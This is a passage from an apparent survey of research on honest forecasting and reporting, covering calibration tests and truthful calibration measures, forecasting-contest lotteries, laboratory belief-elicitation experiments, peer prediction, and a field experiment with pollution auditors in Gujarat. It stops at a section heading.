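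Giving the inspector more time does little to prevent manipulation. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline for rejecting a forecaster. In *Many inspections are manipulable*, Shmaya (2008) extended it to every test that meets a mild mathematical condition, even if the inspector can examine an infinite record of daily forecasts.

The tester can avoid these results by requiring the forecaster to announce a complete theory at the start, with a probability for every possible future, rather than only daily forecasts. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, and Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed tests of this kind that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, object that such tests may take unlimited time and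 that they judge forecasters partly on what they would have predicted after events that never happened.

Fortnow and Vohra's own solution makes bluffing too hard to compute. A long sequence of rainy and dry days can be read as a code for a large number followed by its prime factors. Their test fails a forecaster only if such a sequence occurs and the forecaster gave the correct factors a very low probability once the number was known. An expert who knows the true probabilities rarely fails, because events that deserve a low probability rarely happen. But anyone who could pass on every sequence without knowing the probabilities could also factor any number, which is thought to be infeasible for large ones. Sandroni's theorem therefore depends on unlimited computing power. The test wouldn't catch an ignorant weather forecaster in practice, though, because real weather doesn't encode prime factors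 and the test passes everyone on all other sequences.

Pomatto takes a more practical approach and studies testers who can rule out some possibilities in advance. For example, suppose everyone knows that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and the forecaster must name the bias before 1,000 tosses. To pass, the forecaster must beat a benchmark that starts with every bias equally likely and updates after each toss. If 700 tosses come up heads, only a forecaster who named a bias between about 0.66 and 0.74 passes. An expert who knows that the bias is 0.7 passes about 99 percent of the time, while someone who names a bias at random passes about 7 percent of the time. The trick of ruling out a single sequence no longer works, because no coin behaves that way.

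Pomatto proved that a test can separate experts from bluffers exactly when some average of the possible theories is very different from each of them. In that case, it is enough to compare the forecaster's theory with such an average. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) instead assumes a tester who has beliefs about which processes are likely. Its test separates experts from bluffers with high probability according to those beliefs, and it rejects true experts mainly when the tester would soon have learned the probabilities without them.

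The tester can also compare two forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one within a fixed time, even if the tester knows nothing about the process. The test works because the probability that a bluffer gave to the observed events, divided by the probability that the expert gave them, averages at most 1. The chance that this ratio exceeds 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. A bluffer can avoid losing only by making nearly the same forecasts as the expert, which does the tester no harm. But if neither forecaster is an expert, the test still picks a winner.

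### Why experts lie to look calibrated

Calibration also gives people who do know the probabilities a reason to misreport them. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. The evaluator groups forecasts by their stated probability, finds the gap between that probability and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its group.

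Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, show the problem with a three-day example. Rain has a 50 percent chance on the first day, is impossible on the second and is certain on the third. An honest forecaster says 50, 0 and 100 percent. The 50 percent forecast is off by half whether or not it rains, so the measured error, averaged over three days, is 1/6. A dishonest forecaster also starts with 50 percent. If it rains, they say 50 percent again on the second day, despite knowing it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50 percent again on the third day, despite knowing it will rain. Either way, it rains on half of the days they gave a 50 percent chance, so the measured error is zero.

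If these three days repeat a hundred times, the honest forecaster's record at 50 percent will typically be off by about four rainy days, while the liar's will be perfect. Over T days, the honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to √T. Haghtalab and colleagues found that the honest forecaster's error grows at least this fast, while the liar's stays at zero, under several measures designed to improve on the expected calibration error by treating forecasts of 70 and 69.9 percent as nearly the same. For one of these, the smooth calibration error, they also proved that lying can reduce the error by about this much whenever the events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so the problem is not limited to unusual sequences.

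Under the expected calibration error, an honest forecaster's total error can grow in proportion to T. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Almost every honest forecast is then a different number and forms its own group, so the average error is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 50 percent has only one group and, after 10,000 events, an average error of about 0.004.

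Some evaluators care most about how much people could lose by acting on the forecasts. U-calibration measures this by comparing their results with what they would have achieved by acting on the best single probability for all the events. Haghtalab and colleagues found that honest forecasts could receive a penalty of √T on this measure when dishonest ones received only a fixed penalty. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found cases where the penalty is proportional to T for honest forecasts and only √T for dishonest ones.

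The Brier score avoids these problems, but it doesn't measure calibration. An expert who correctly gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads receives a penalty of 0.25 per toss, however many tosses there are.

### Truthful measures of calibration

Haghtalab and colleagues' remedy is to toss a coin for each forecast, keep only the forecasts that come up heads, and compute the smooth calibration error on those. The measure averages this error over all possible tosses. In the three-day example, the liar's false forecast cancels the first day's error only if the evaluator keeps both days, and half the time only one of them is kept. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. This holds when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, even if the events depend on one another.

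Qiao and Zhao applied the same sampling idea to a measure that also limits how much people can lose by trusting the forecasts. Honesty is again within a constant factor of the best strategy if the events are independent. For dependent events, the guarantee requires some random noise in the true probabilities and weakens as the noise shrinks. They proved that without noise, any measure that protects decision-makers in this way and gives honest forecasts of fair coins a small error can greatly reward lying.

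In August 2025, Hartline and colleagues published the first perfectly truthful calibration measure. It covers an easier setting, in which the events are independent and the forecaster states all the probabilities before seeing any outcome. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, the evaluator splits the forecasts into those below the cutoff and the rest. For each group, the evaluator subtracts the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts and squares the difference. The error is the sum of the two squares divided by T², where T is the total number of events, averaged over all cutoffs.

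With the usual measures, a forecaster gains by putting many events into one group, because luck averages out there. Under this measure, luck adds the same total on average however the forecaster groups the events, because each event contributes p(1 − p), where p is its true probability. The rest of the expected error can't be negative, and it is zero for an honest forecaster.

Perfect truthfulness here means that no lie scores better than honesty, though some lies score equally well. For example, if the true probabilities in a known batch average 50 percent, a forecaster who says 50 percent every time does as well as an honest one. Honesty is strictly best only if the forecaster must choose a rule for making forecasts before the evaluator draws the cases at random. Developers usually test machine-learning models this way, such as one that estimates whether a tumour is malignant. *Truthful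 Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to more than two outcomes. In its experiments, changing the number of groups could reverse the ranking of models under measures that aren't truthful, while rankings under a truthful measure were more stable.

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that when forecasters see each outcome before making the next forecast, no calibration measure can be perfectly truthful and also separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose that ten days with a 50 percent chance of rain precede ten days of certain rain. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. A forecaster who honestly said 50 percent on those days then looks badly miscalibrated, but can repair the record by saying 50 percent on the rainy days too, instead of 100 percent.

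Because such histories are so rare, the reward for lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues take an ordinary calibration measure, ignore any error small enough to be due to chance, and add a small fraction of the Brier score. An honest forecaster's expected error then exceeds the lowest possible by at most a small amount, which shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows.

### Prizes for the best score

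A contest can undo a proper score's incentive to report honestly. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has probability 0.7, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. If one reports 0.7, the other can also report 0.7 and win half the time, with ties split evenly, or report 0.71 and win whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. Reporting 0.71 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

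The first forecaster then has the same reason to report 0.72. They stop raising their reports only when both reach 1, because a forecaster who then reports less wins only 30 percent of the time. A good forecaster may even have no chance of winning with an honest report. If an event has probability 0.5 and three contestants report 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the one who correctly reports 0.5 always loses to one of the others.

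Some contestants choose their forecasts strategically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. By his account, he modelled what rivals would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The paper also cites a model in which exaggeration can help the organizer, because the simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones, though better ways of combining forecasts can make use of honest reports.

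They proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without using chance. Their remedy is a lottery. With n contestants and scores between 0 and 1, contestant i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n)(Sᵢ − average score of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. Contestants can't influence the others' scores, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score. In the example, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.7 lowers the chance of winning from 50 percent to 49.995 percent. As in other schemes that reward people with chances of winning a prize, the contestants' attitudes to risk don't matter.

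However, the best of 100 forecasters can have at most a 2 percent chance of winning this lottery. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Honesty remains strictly best only if the contestants also believe the events are independent. If they think the events are linked, as election results in neighbouring states are, winning an event's lottery may matter more when the event happens than when it doesn't, and they can gain by overstating the event's probability.

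Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, studied how many events such a contest needs. Witkowski and colleagues' proof required a number that grows with n² log n. Frongillo and colleagues showed that n log n is enough for the same lotteries, and that no slower rate of growth is. They also proposed a different draw, in which a contestant's chance of winning is proportional to e^(ηF), where F is the contestant's total score and η is a small number. Each event then changes the chance of winning almost in proportion to its score, so honesty is nearly optimal. They proved that a contestant never gains by misreporting a probability by more than 4η, and that the number of events need only grow with log n, as it would if everyone were honest.

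The constants are still large. Landgraf's contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. Suppose the organizer wants a 95 percent chance of picking someone whose average score is within 0.1 of the best. This is a loose standard, since a forecaster who misses every true probability by 0.3 would meet it even if the best forecaster were perfect. If everyone were honest, giving the prize to the top scorer would achieve that chance with about 1,800 events. According to the formulas, 2.3 million events are enough to guarantee it with the separate lotteries, and 196,000 are enough with the newer draw.

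These are worst-case guarantees, and a smaller contest might do better. But with η at 0.0025, which keeps misreports within one percentage point, a forecaster who led a rival by 0.1 per event over all 2,278 events would be only about 1.8 times as likely to win as that rival. The organizer can raise η to favour the leader more, but forecasters would then exaggerate more.

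## Laboratory experiments with people

The theorems describe agents who work out which report pays best and then make it. Experimenters can test whether people do this by giving them a private fact, paying them under a rule that should reward honesty, and counting the false reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, argue that a rule should be incentive compatible in theory and also meet two weak conditions in practice. First, telling people how the rule pays should make them more honest. Second, when people choose directly among the payoffs the rule offers, most should pick the one that is best for them in theory. A rule that passes such tests is *behaviorally incentive compatible*.

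Researchers tested the binarized scoring rule, which rewards people with chances of winning a prize so that their attitudes to risk shouldn't matter. Many economists already preferred it to other ways of measuring beliefs.

### Reporting a known probability

Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability that a random draw would select the red one. Their first task was to report this probability back, which they did ten times, with probabilities of 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent. They could win $8. The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning.

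The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they knew. In the first group, the screen showed the chance of winning with each urn as the student moved a slider. A report of 80 percent, for example, gave a 96 percent chance if the urn was red and a 36 percent chance if it was blue. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. A third saw no payoff figures. A fourth started without figures but learned after each round the chance of winning that its reports had given. A fifth read a short description of how the prize draw worked, also without figures.

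The table shows the percentage of reports that differed from the stated probability. For stated probabilities other than 50 percent, the last two columns split the false reports by direction, leaving out the few that crossed to the other side of 50 percent.

| What students knew | All reports | At 50% | At other probabilities | Towards 50% | Towards nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payoff figures | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
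| Figures and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No payoff figures | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |
| Verbal description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

With the full figures on the screen, 85 percent of the students misreported at least once, and the average false report was off by 17 percentage points. The figures made almost no difference when the true probability was 50 percent. At other probabilities they more than doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports were shifted towards 50 percent.

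People in the feedback group became less accurate as they learned what their reports earned. By the last two rounds, their false reports towards the nearer extreme were three times as common as those towards 50 percent, which fits poorly with Danz and colleagues' interpretation of the decline as a growing bias towards the middle. The result is good evidence that learning the payoffs produces false reports, but weak evidence about their direction.

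The students also revised their reports after seeing balls drawn from the selected urn. This was harder because they had to work out the new probability themselves. When the correct answer was well away from both 50 percent and certainty, 11.6 percent of reports in the group with full figures were exactly 50 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in the group without them.

To test the second condition, the experimenters dropped the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as under the binarized rule, and told them that the red ticket would count with probability 20 or 30 percent. Half of the participants chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one when the probability was 20 percent, and 38 percent did when it was 30 percent. In each case, about a fifth chose a pair with less equal chances, so at most 30 percent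 in the first case and 43 percent in the second can have chosen the best pair. This test was harder than the urn task because nobody had told the participants which choice was best.

### Why visible payoffs distort reports

Misreporting costs students little money under this rule. A student who reports 70 percent instead of 80 loses only eight cents on average. The losses were just as small for the students who saw no figures. Seeing the figures may have shown students how small the losses were, but that doesn't explain why their reports moved towards the middle. The calculator should have made the small losses even plainer, yet students who had it made fewer false reports.

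A wish to hedge would explain the direction, because reports closer to 50 percent make the chances of winning more equal between the two urns. A report of 50 percent gives a 75 percent chance of winning with either urn. Several students said afterwards that they had chosen 50 percent deliberately, and one mistakenly thought it "was my best chance of making the most money", when an honest report of 80 percent wins 84 percent of the time on average.

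The mistake suggests that some students failed to combine the two chances into one. When the calculator did this for them, false reports were no longer more likely to go towards the middle than towards the nearer extreme. Danz and colleagues roughly estimate that, at probabilities other than 50 percent, 38 percent of false reports came from the task itself, 25 percent from failure to combine the chances and 37 percent from some other feature of the payoffs, such as the opportunity to hedge. The 25 percent is probably too low, because some students seem to have been unable to make much use of the calculator. Students who scored well on a test of reflective thinking made fewer false reports than others only when they had it. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, because students who avoided risk in other choices were no more likely to misreport.

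Sun (2022) found more evidence of confusion with a different rule in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*. A participant reports a probability, and the computer draws a random number. If the number is no higher than the report, the participant wins a bonus when the event happens. Otherwise the participant wins the bonus with a probability equal to the number drawn. Honesty is best because it always gives the participant the better of the two bets. In an online experiment with 99 people, those who saw the full rule but missed at least one of four questions about it misreported 23 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen it. Those who got all four right misreported only one point more often. However, people who pass such a quiz may simply be more careful, so the comparison can't show that a better explanation would have made the others honest.

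### Effects on a study of gender and competition

A bias towards the middle can change a study's conclusions. In 2007 Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men chose a tournament over a fixed payment per correct answer more often than women with similar results did, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with 142 students. The students added two-digit numbers, chose how to be paid, and later reported their chances of having finished first, second, third and fourth in a group of four.

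Among students who saw no payoff figures for these reports, women rated their chance of finishing first 15 points lower than men with similar results did. Adjusting for confidence reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 to 15 points. Among students who saw the figures, the confidence gap was only 4 points, and the gap in entry was 36 points before adjusting for confidence and 38 after. A researcher who had studied only this second group would have concluded that confidence had nothing to do with the gender gap in entry.

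The groups were small, though. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could easily produce this difference. The replication illustrates how the bias could mislead a researcher, but the urn experiment is much stronger evidence that the bias exists.

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the middle. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but is little evidence of whether other people would behave the same way. Healy and Kagel, who studied teams that discussed their reports in a chat, found very low rates of misreporting under the binarized rule when the questions were easy. They attribute misreporting on hard questions to confusion and mistakes, and found very little sign of deliberate manipulation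 in the chats. When they repeated the Pittsburgh experiment, the results depended on the design of the screen. The 41.5 percent figure is therefore best read as the result of one way of presenting the rule.

### What the payments contribute

A researcher who only wants accurate answers might hide the payoffs and tell people that honesty is best. In the Pittsburgh experiment, this halved the rate of false reports. Only one of the 60 students in that group asked for details of the payment rule, so the experimenters could presumably have used a different rule, or paid a flat fee, and received nearly the same reports. The scoring rule only made the experimenters' advice true, which matters to a laboratory that wants people to keep trusting it, but the theory gives incentives a much larger role.

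Hiding the payoffs would also be a poor defence against people with something to gain. The students had no reason to misstate a probability they had just read on a screen, but a forecaster who wants a project approved has one. Anyone scored repeatedly will learn from the results, as the feedback group did within a few rounds.

The ordinary quadratic rule has the same problem as the binarized rule. At probabilities other than 50 percent, showing people its payoffs raised false reports from 25.6 to 39.2 percent. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs all fail their tests, and that the payoffs discourage honesty. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compare complex payment rules with simply asking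 people, and find that the theoretical advantages of the complex rules did not always produce better data.

The 2022 paper cites older studies in which incentive-compatible rules did better than other payment rules, and both did better than no payment. Paying people by a rule can improve their answers even if the rule works better when they don't see its details.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions with simpler rewards. If a theory predicts that people will act differently once they think an event is more than 30 percent likely, a researcher can ask only whether they think so. In the original gender study, participants earned a dollar for guessing their rank correctly, a reward that is easy to understand and gives them no way to hedge. A later study of 263 people with the same question found the same pattern, including a large gender gap in confidence that explained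 part of the gap in tournament entry. However, a guess of first place doesn't show whether the person was 40 or 90 percent sure.

### Auctions and the visibility of a dominant strategy

Bidders in a sealed second-price auction also do best by bidding their true value, but many people don't. In a 1987 experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin, prices in these auctions stayed about 11 percent above the level that honest bids would have produced. In ascending auctions, prices soon settled close to that level. Kagel and Levin reported in 1993 that most bids in their second-price auctions were above the bidder's value and fewer than a third were equal to it. Overbidding costs nothing in most rounds, so bidders are slow to learn to avoid it.

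Shengwu Li compared the two kinds of auction in 2017 to test his theory of obviously strategyproof mechanisms, in which people can recognise the best strategy without reasoning case by case. Bids were again closer to true values in the ascending auction. He also had groups of four divide four prizes in order of priority. When members took turns choosing from the remaining prizes, which is obviously strategyproof, 7 percent of the games ended differently from how they would have if everyone had been honest. When they submitted full rankings in advance, which is strategyproof but not obviously so, 36 percent did.

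Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch later repeated the experiment with three formats between the sealed-bid and ascending auctions, and their results cast doubt on Li's explanation. According to his theory, bids should improve when people decide during the auction whether to stay in, instead of naming a price beforehand, but that change had no significant effect. Bids did improve when people who had already submitted a sealed bid watched a price clock rise, and again when bidders could see their rivals drop out. The advantage of ascending auctions is well established, but it may come more from how they present the problem than from the property Li defined.

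A better description of a mechanism might encourage honest reporting without any change to the rules. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas proposed telling participants that other people's reports determine a menu of possible results, and that the mechanism gives them whatever they ranked highest on that menu. With Guy Ishai, they tested descriptions of deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools that is strategyproof for the students. Many participants learned to calculate its results without understanding that they couldn't gain by lying. A description of strategyproofness in terms of menus was much better at conveying this, but its average effect on behaviour was small. Participants who understood strategyproofness well nearly always reported honestly.

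### Peer prediction as a repeated game

Under peer prediction, honesty is usually one equilibrium among several. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled test of which equilibrium people choose. Nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, played children who each receive a sweet from the same house on Halloween. There were two types of house. M&M's made up 20 percent of the sweets at one type and 70 percent at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player saw only their own sweet, then told a clown it was one kind or the other. The clown couldn't check, and paid each player according to everyone's claims.

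Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of one another's earlier claims. Under the first payment rule, honest players would have earned 91 cents a round on average. If everyone claimed M&M's, each earned $1.50. By the end, about 45 percent of the groups were all claiming M&M's, and only 5 percent had settled on honest reporting.

The experimenters then changed the rule to make this coordination harder. When they paid the same for agreeing on either sweet, 36 percent of the groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and fewer than 4 percent settled on honesty. A third rule, for groups of four, removed the equilibria in which everyone makes the same claim. A fourth kept these equilibria but paid 15 cents a round in them, compared with 50 cents for honesty. Both of these rules stopped most groups from coordinating,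 but no group settled on honesty. Under the third rule 20 percent of individual players were honest throughout, and under the fourth 16 percent were, while many others seemed to choose almost at random.

A final group of players received 90 cents a round whatever they claimed, and two thirds of them were honest in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than strategic play. But the players on fixed pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so they had nobody to coordinate with or imitate. Coordination was also unusually easy in the game because the same few people stayed together for many rounds. The experiment tested rules for single questions, not the later methods that compare answers across tasks.

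*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) reports a forecasting trial that used correlated agreement, one of those later methods. For seven days in October 2018, 891 Mechanical Turk workers could update their forecasts on 18 questions, such as whether the price of bitcoin would pass $6,500. One group was paid based on the Brier score after the outcomes were known. A second received daily peer-prediction payments, and a third received both. The fourth group was paid based on the Brier score but also learned each day how its peer-prediction scores ranked.

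Daily payments led people to return and revise their forecasts more often. But the most accurate forecasts generally came from the two groups paid only by the Brier score, with or without the daily ranking. Mandal and colleagues expect the ranking to work best over longer periods because it keeps forecasters engaged. Their evidence is weak, since workers who saw rankings returned less often than those who didn't. The ranking increased updates among the 75 most active workers in each group, but it may also have affected which workers were most active.

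Lehmann objects that the trial's method had nothing to do with long-term forecasting and that the forecasts were worse on average than random guesses. He also objects that the payments compared workers with people from an earlier tournament, but according to the paper, the trial paired each worker's forecast with those of 100 other users. It used the tournament's forecasts to decide which pairs counted as matching and to set the scale of the payments.

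### Paying for effort

In the Halloween game, people needed no effort to find the truth, and most of those on fixed pay reported it. Payments matter more when people must work to find the answer. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) presents a rule for yes-or-no questions that is simple enough to explain in full. Everyone sees what share of people is expected to say "yes". Those who say "yes" gain money if the actual share is higher and lose money if it is lower, and the payoffs are reversed for those who say "no". If 60 percent are expected to say "yes" and 82 percent do, each person who said "yes" earns 22 pence and each person who said "no" loses 22 pence. People whose own experience points to "yes" should expect others to have had similar experiences, so honesty is an equilibrium.

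In the first experiment, 210 students saw ten pairs of boxes filled with yellow and blue balls and had to say which box in each pair the experimenters had selected. They could see one ball from the selected box before answering if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, paying for correct answers raised the share who did the counting by 23 percentage points. Peer betting, which does not use the correct answers, raised it by 14 to 16 points.

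Students who had drawn a ball usually chose the box it pointed to, and this was as true under the flat fee as under the other rules. The payments therefore increased students' effort but not their honesty. This fits the urn and Halloween experiments, in which many people correctly reported a fact they knew even though they saw no financial reason to. It also suggests that those experiments understate the value of incentives, because they gave people the information without requiring any effort to get it.

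In the second experiment, run in autumn 2020, students in Britain said whether they had broken Covid-19 guidance in the past week, for example by standing too close to someone in a queue. With the previous week's answers as the benchmark, peer betting raised admissions by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Merely showing people the benchmark had no clear effect. Peer betting made no obvious difference when the question was whether they had done these things at least twice.

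Baillon and colleagues interpret the extra admissions as greater honesty, which is plausible because people tend to hide such behaviour. But the rule also gave people another reason to say "yes". The first week's benchmark came from a survey that paid a flat fee, so anyone who expected the new payments to raise admissions could profit by admitting something, whether or not it was true. The second week's benchmark came from people who had already faced peer betting, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Lehmann adds that peer betting lowered participants' self-reported understanding of the survey, and that a very similar betting rule had no effect on honesty in another study.

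### Telling people that honesty pays

Peer betting is unusual in that its designers explained the payments to participants without telling them that honesty was best. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for questions without a checkable answer and found limited and generally weak evidence that they make people honest. He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Most are too complicated to explain, so experimenters often tell people only that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it tests the claim and not the mechanism, since participants would see the same instructions if the experimenters paid them in some other way.

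Just telling people that honesty pays works fairly well. In a 2013 study by Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec, people deciding with real money gave away 44 percent of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77 percent, or 47 percent if they had been told that honesty paid. In a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, 40 percent voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81 percent when it was hypothetical. Telling people that honesty paid lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent, and warning them that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked just as well.

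A few experiments come closer to testing a mechanism. In one of Weaver and Prelec's, participants said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honesty would be rewarded, but after each question they saw their scores under the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards surprisingly common answers. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores. In a trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 people, paying participants to predict the forecasts of a team with an excellent record made them about as accurate as paying them according to the actual outcomes, and more accurate than not paying for accuracy. But these participants may have regarded the team's forecasts as almost equivalent to the truth, and they might have behaved differently if their pay had depended on people no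 better informed than themselves.

The intimidation method also carries a risk, because the claim that honesty pays best can be false. Lehmann cites a study in which honest respondents did not earn the most. If people discover this, they may stop believing the instructions, which accounted for most of the method's effect.

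## Field experiments with real stakes

Environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, could lose clients by reporting honestly, whereas a student who misreports the contents of an urn in an experiment loses only a few cents and has no client to please. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed in private that the reports were unreliable.

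Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. During 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants came under new rules, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those 233 plants and paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, half of them within ten days of the audit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

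### What the repeat measurements revealed

The colleges could measure the true values, which is unusual in a field experiment. Late in the second year, they also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors beforehand.

Auditors under the old rules reported dust from boiler chimneys just below the legal limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, for 73 percent of plants, and above the limit for only 7 percent. The repeat readings placed 19 percent of plants just below the limit and 59 percent above it. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the repeat readings would have clustered below the limit too.

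Across all pollutants, 56 percent of the repeat readings met the legal limits, compared with 84 percent of the auditors' own. Auditors had therefore falsely passed about 29 readings in every hundred. The new rules reduced this by 23 readings per hundred, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat measurements.

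About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could bias the comparison if the missing plants differed between the groups. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data to resemble the full set of plants, the reduction was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

Many auditors under the old rules probably never took the measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant cost around 40,000.

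In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules simultaneously. Duflo and colleagues compared readings within each firm over the two years and found that those from plants under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. So the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. A laboratory could test the same payment rule on students, but it couldn't easily reproduce a profession that had spent more than a decade adapting to the old rule.

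### From honest readings to cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

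The size of the effect depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings shrinks the estimated reduction in pollution to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because the plants had records of violations and their other samples were also dirty.

The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the pollution cuts. A good explanation is that an honest report gave a plant a strong reason to change only if a serious penalty was likely to follow. When the regulator's inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases, compared with under 10 percent for plants less than 50 percent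 over the limit.

The researchers also tested extra visits by the regulator's own inspectors. The evaluation report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the extra visits roughly doubled inspections, from two to four a year, and led to more citations. A preliminary analysis found no significant effect on pollution, but the estimated reduction of about 0.1 standard deviations was close to the capped figure for the audit reform. The trial is therefore weak evidence that better audits reduce pollution more than extra inspections do.

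Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the audit reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at $7,300.

### Why the parts of the package cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change alone. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling.

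The higher fee alone probably doesn't explain the results. An auditor who switched from inventing readings to taking them spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while average pay rose by only 21,000. Auditors needed another reason to do the work, such as fear of being caught.

The bonus started a year late, so there is separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, and then fell again. Plants under the old rules showed no jump. The bonus is the most likely cause, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

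The bonus formula took the difference between each audit reading and the repeat reading, scaled it by the usual spread for that pollutant, and averaged the results. Because positive and negative differences can cancel out, an auditor could in principle hide an understated reading by overstating another. Averaging the absolute values of the scaled differences would prevent this.

### Neighbours who can spot a good business

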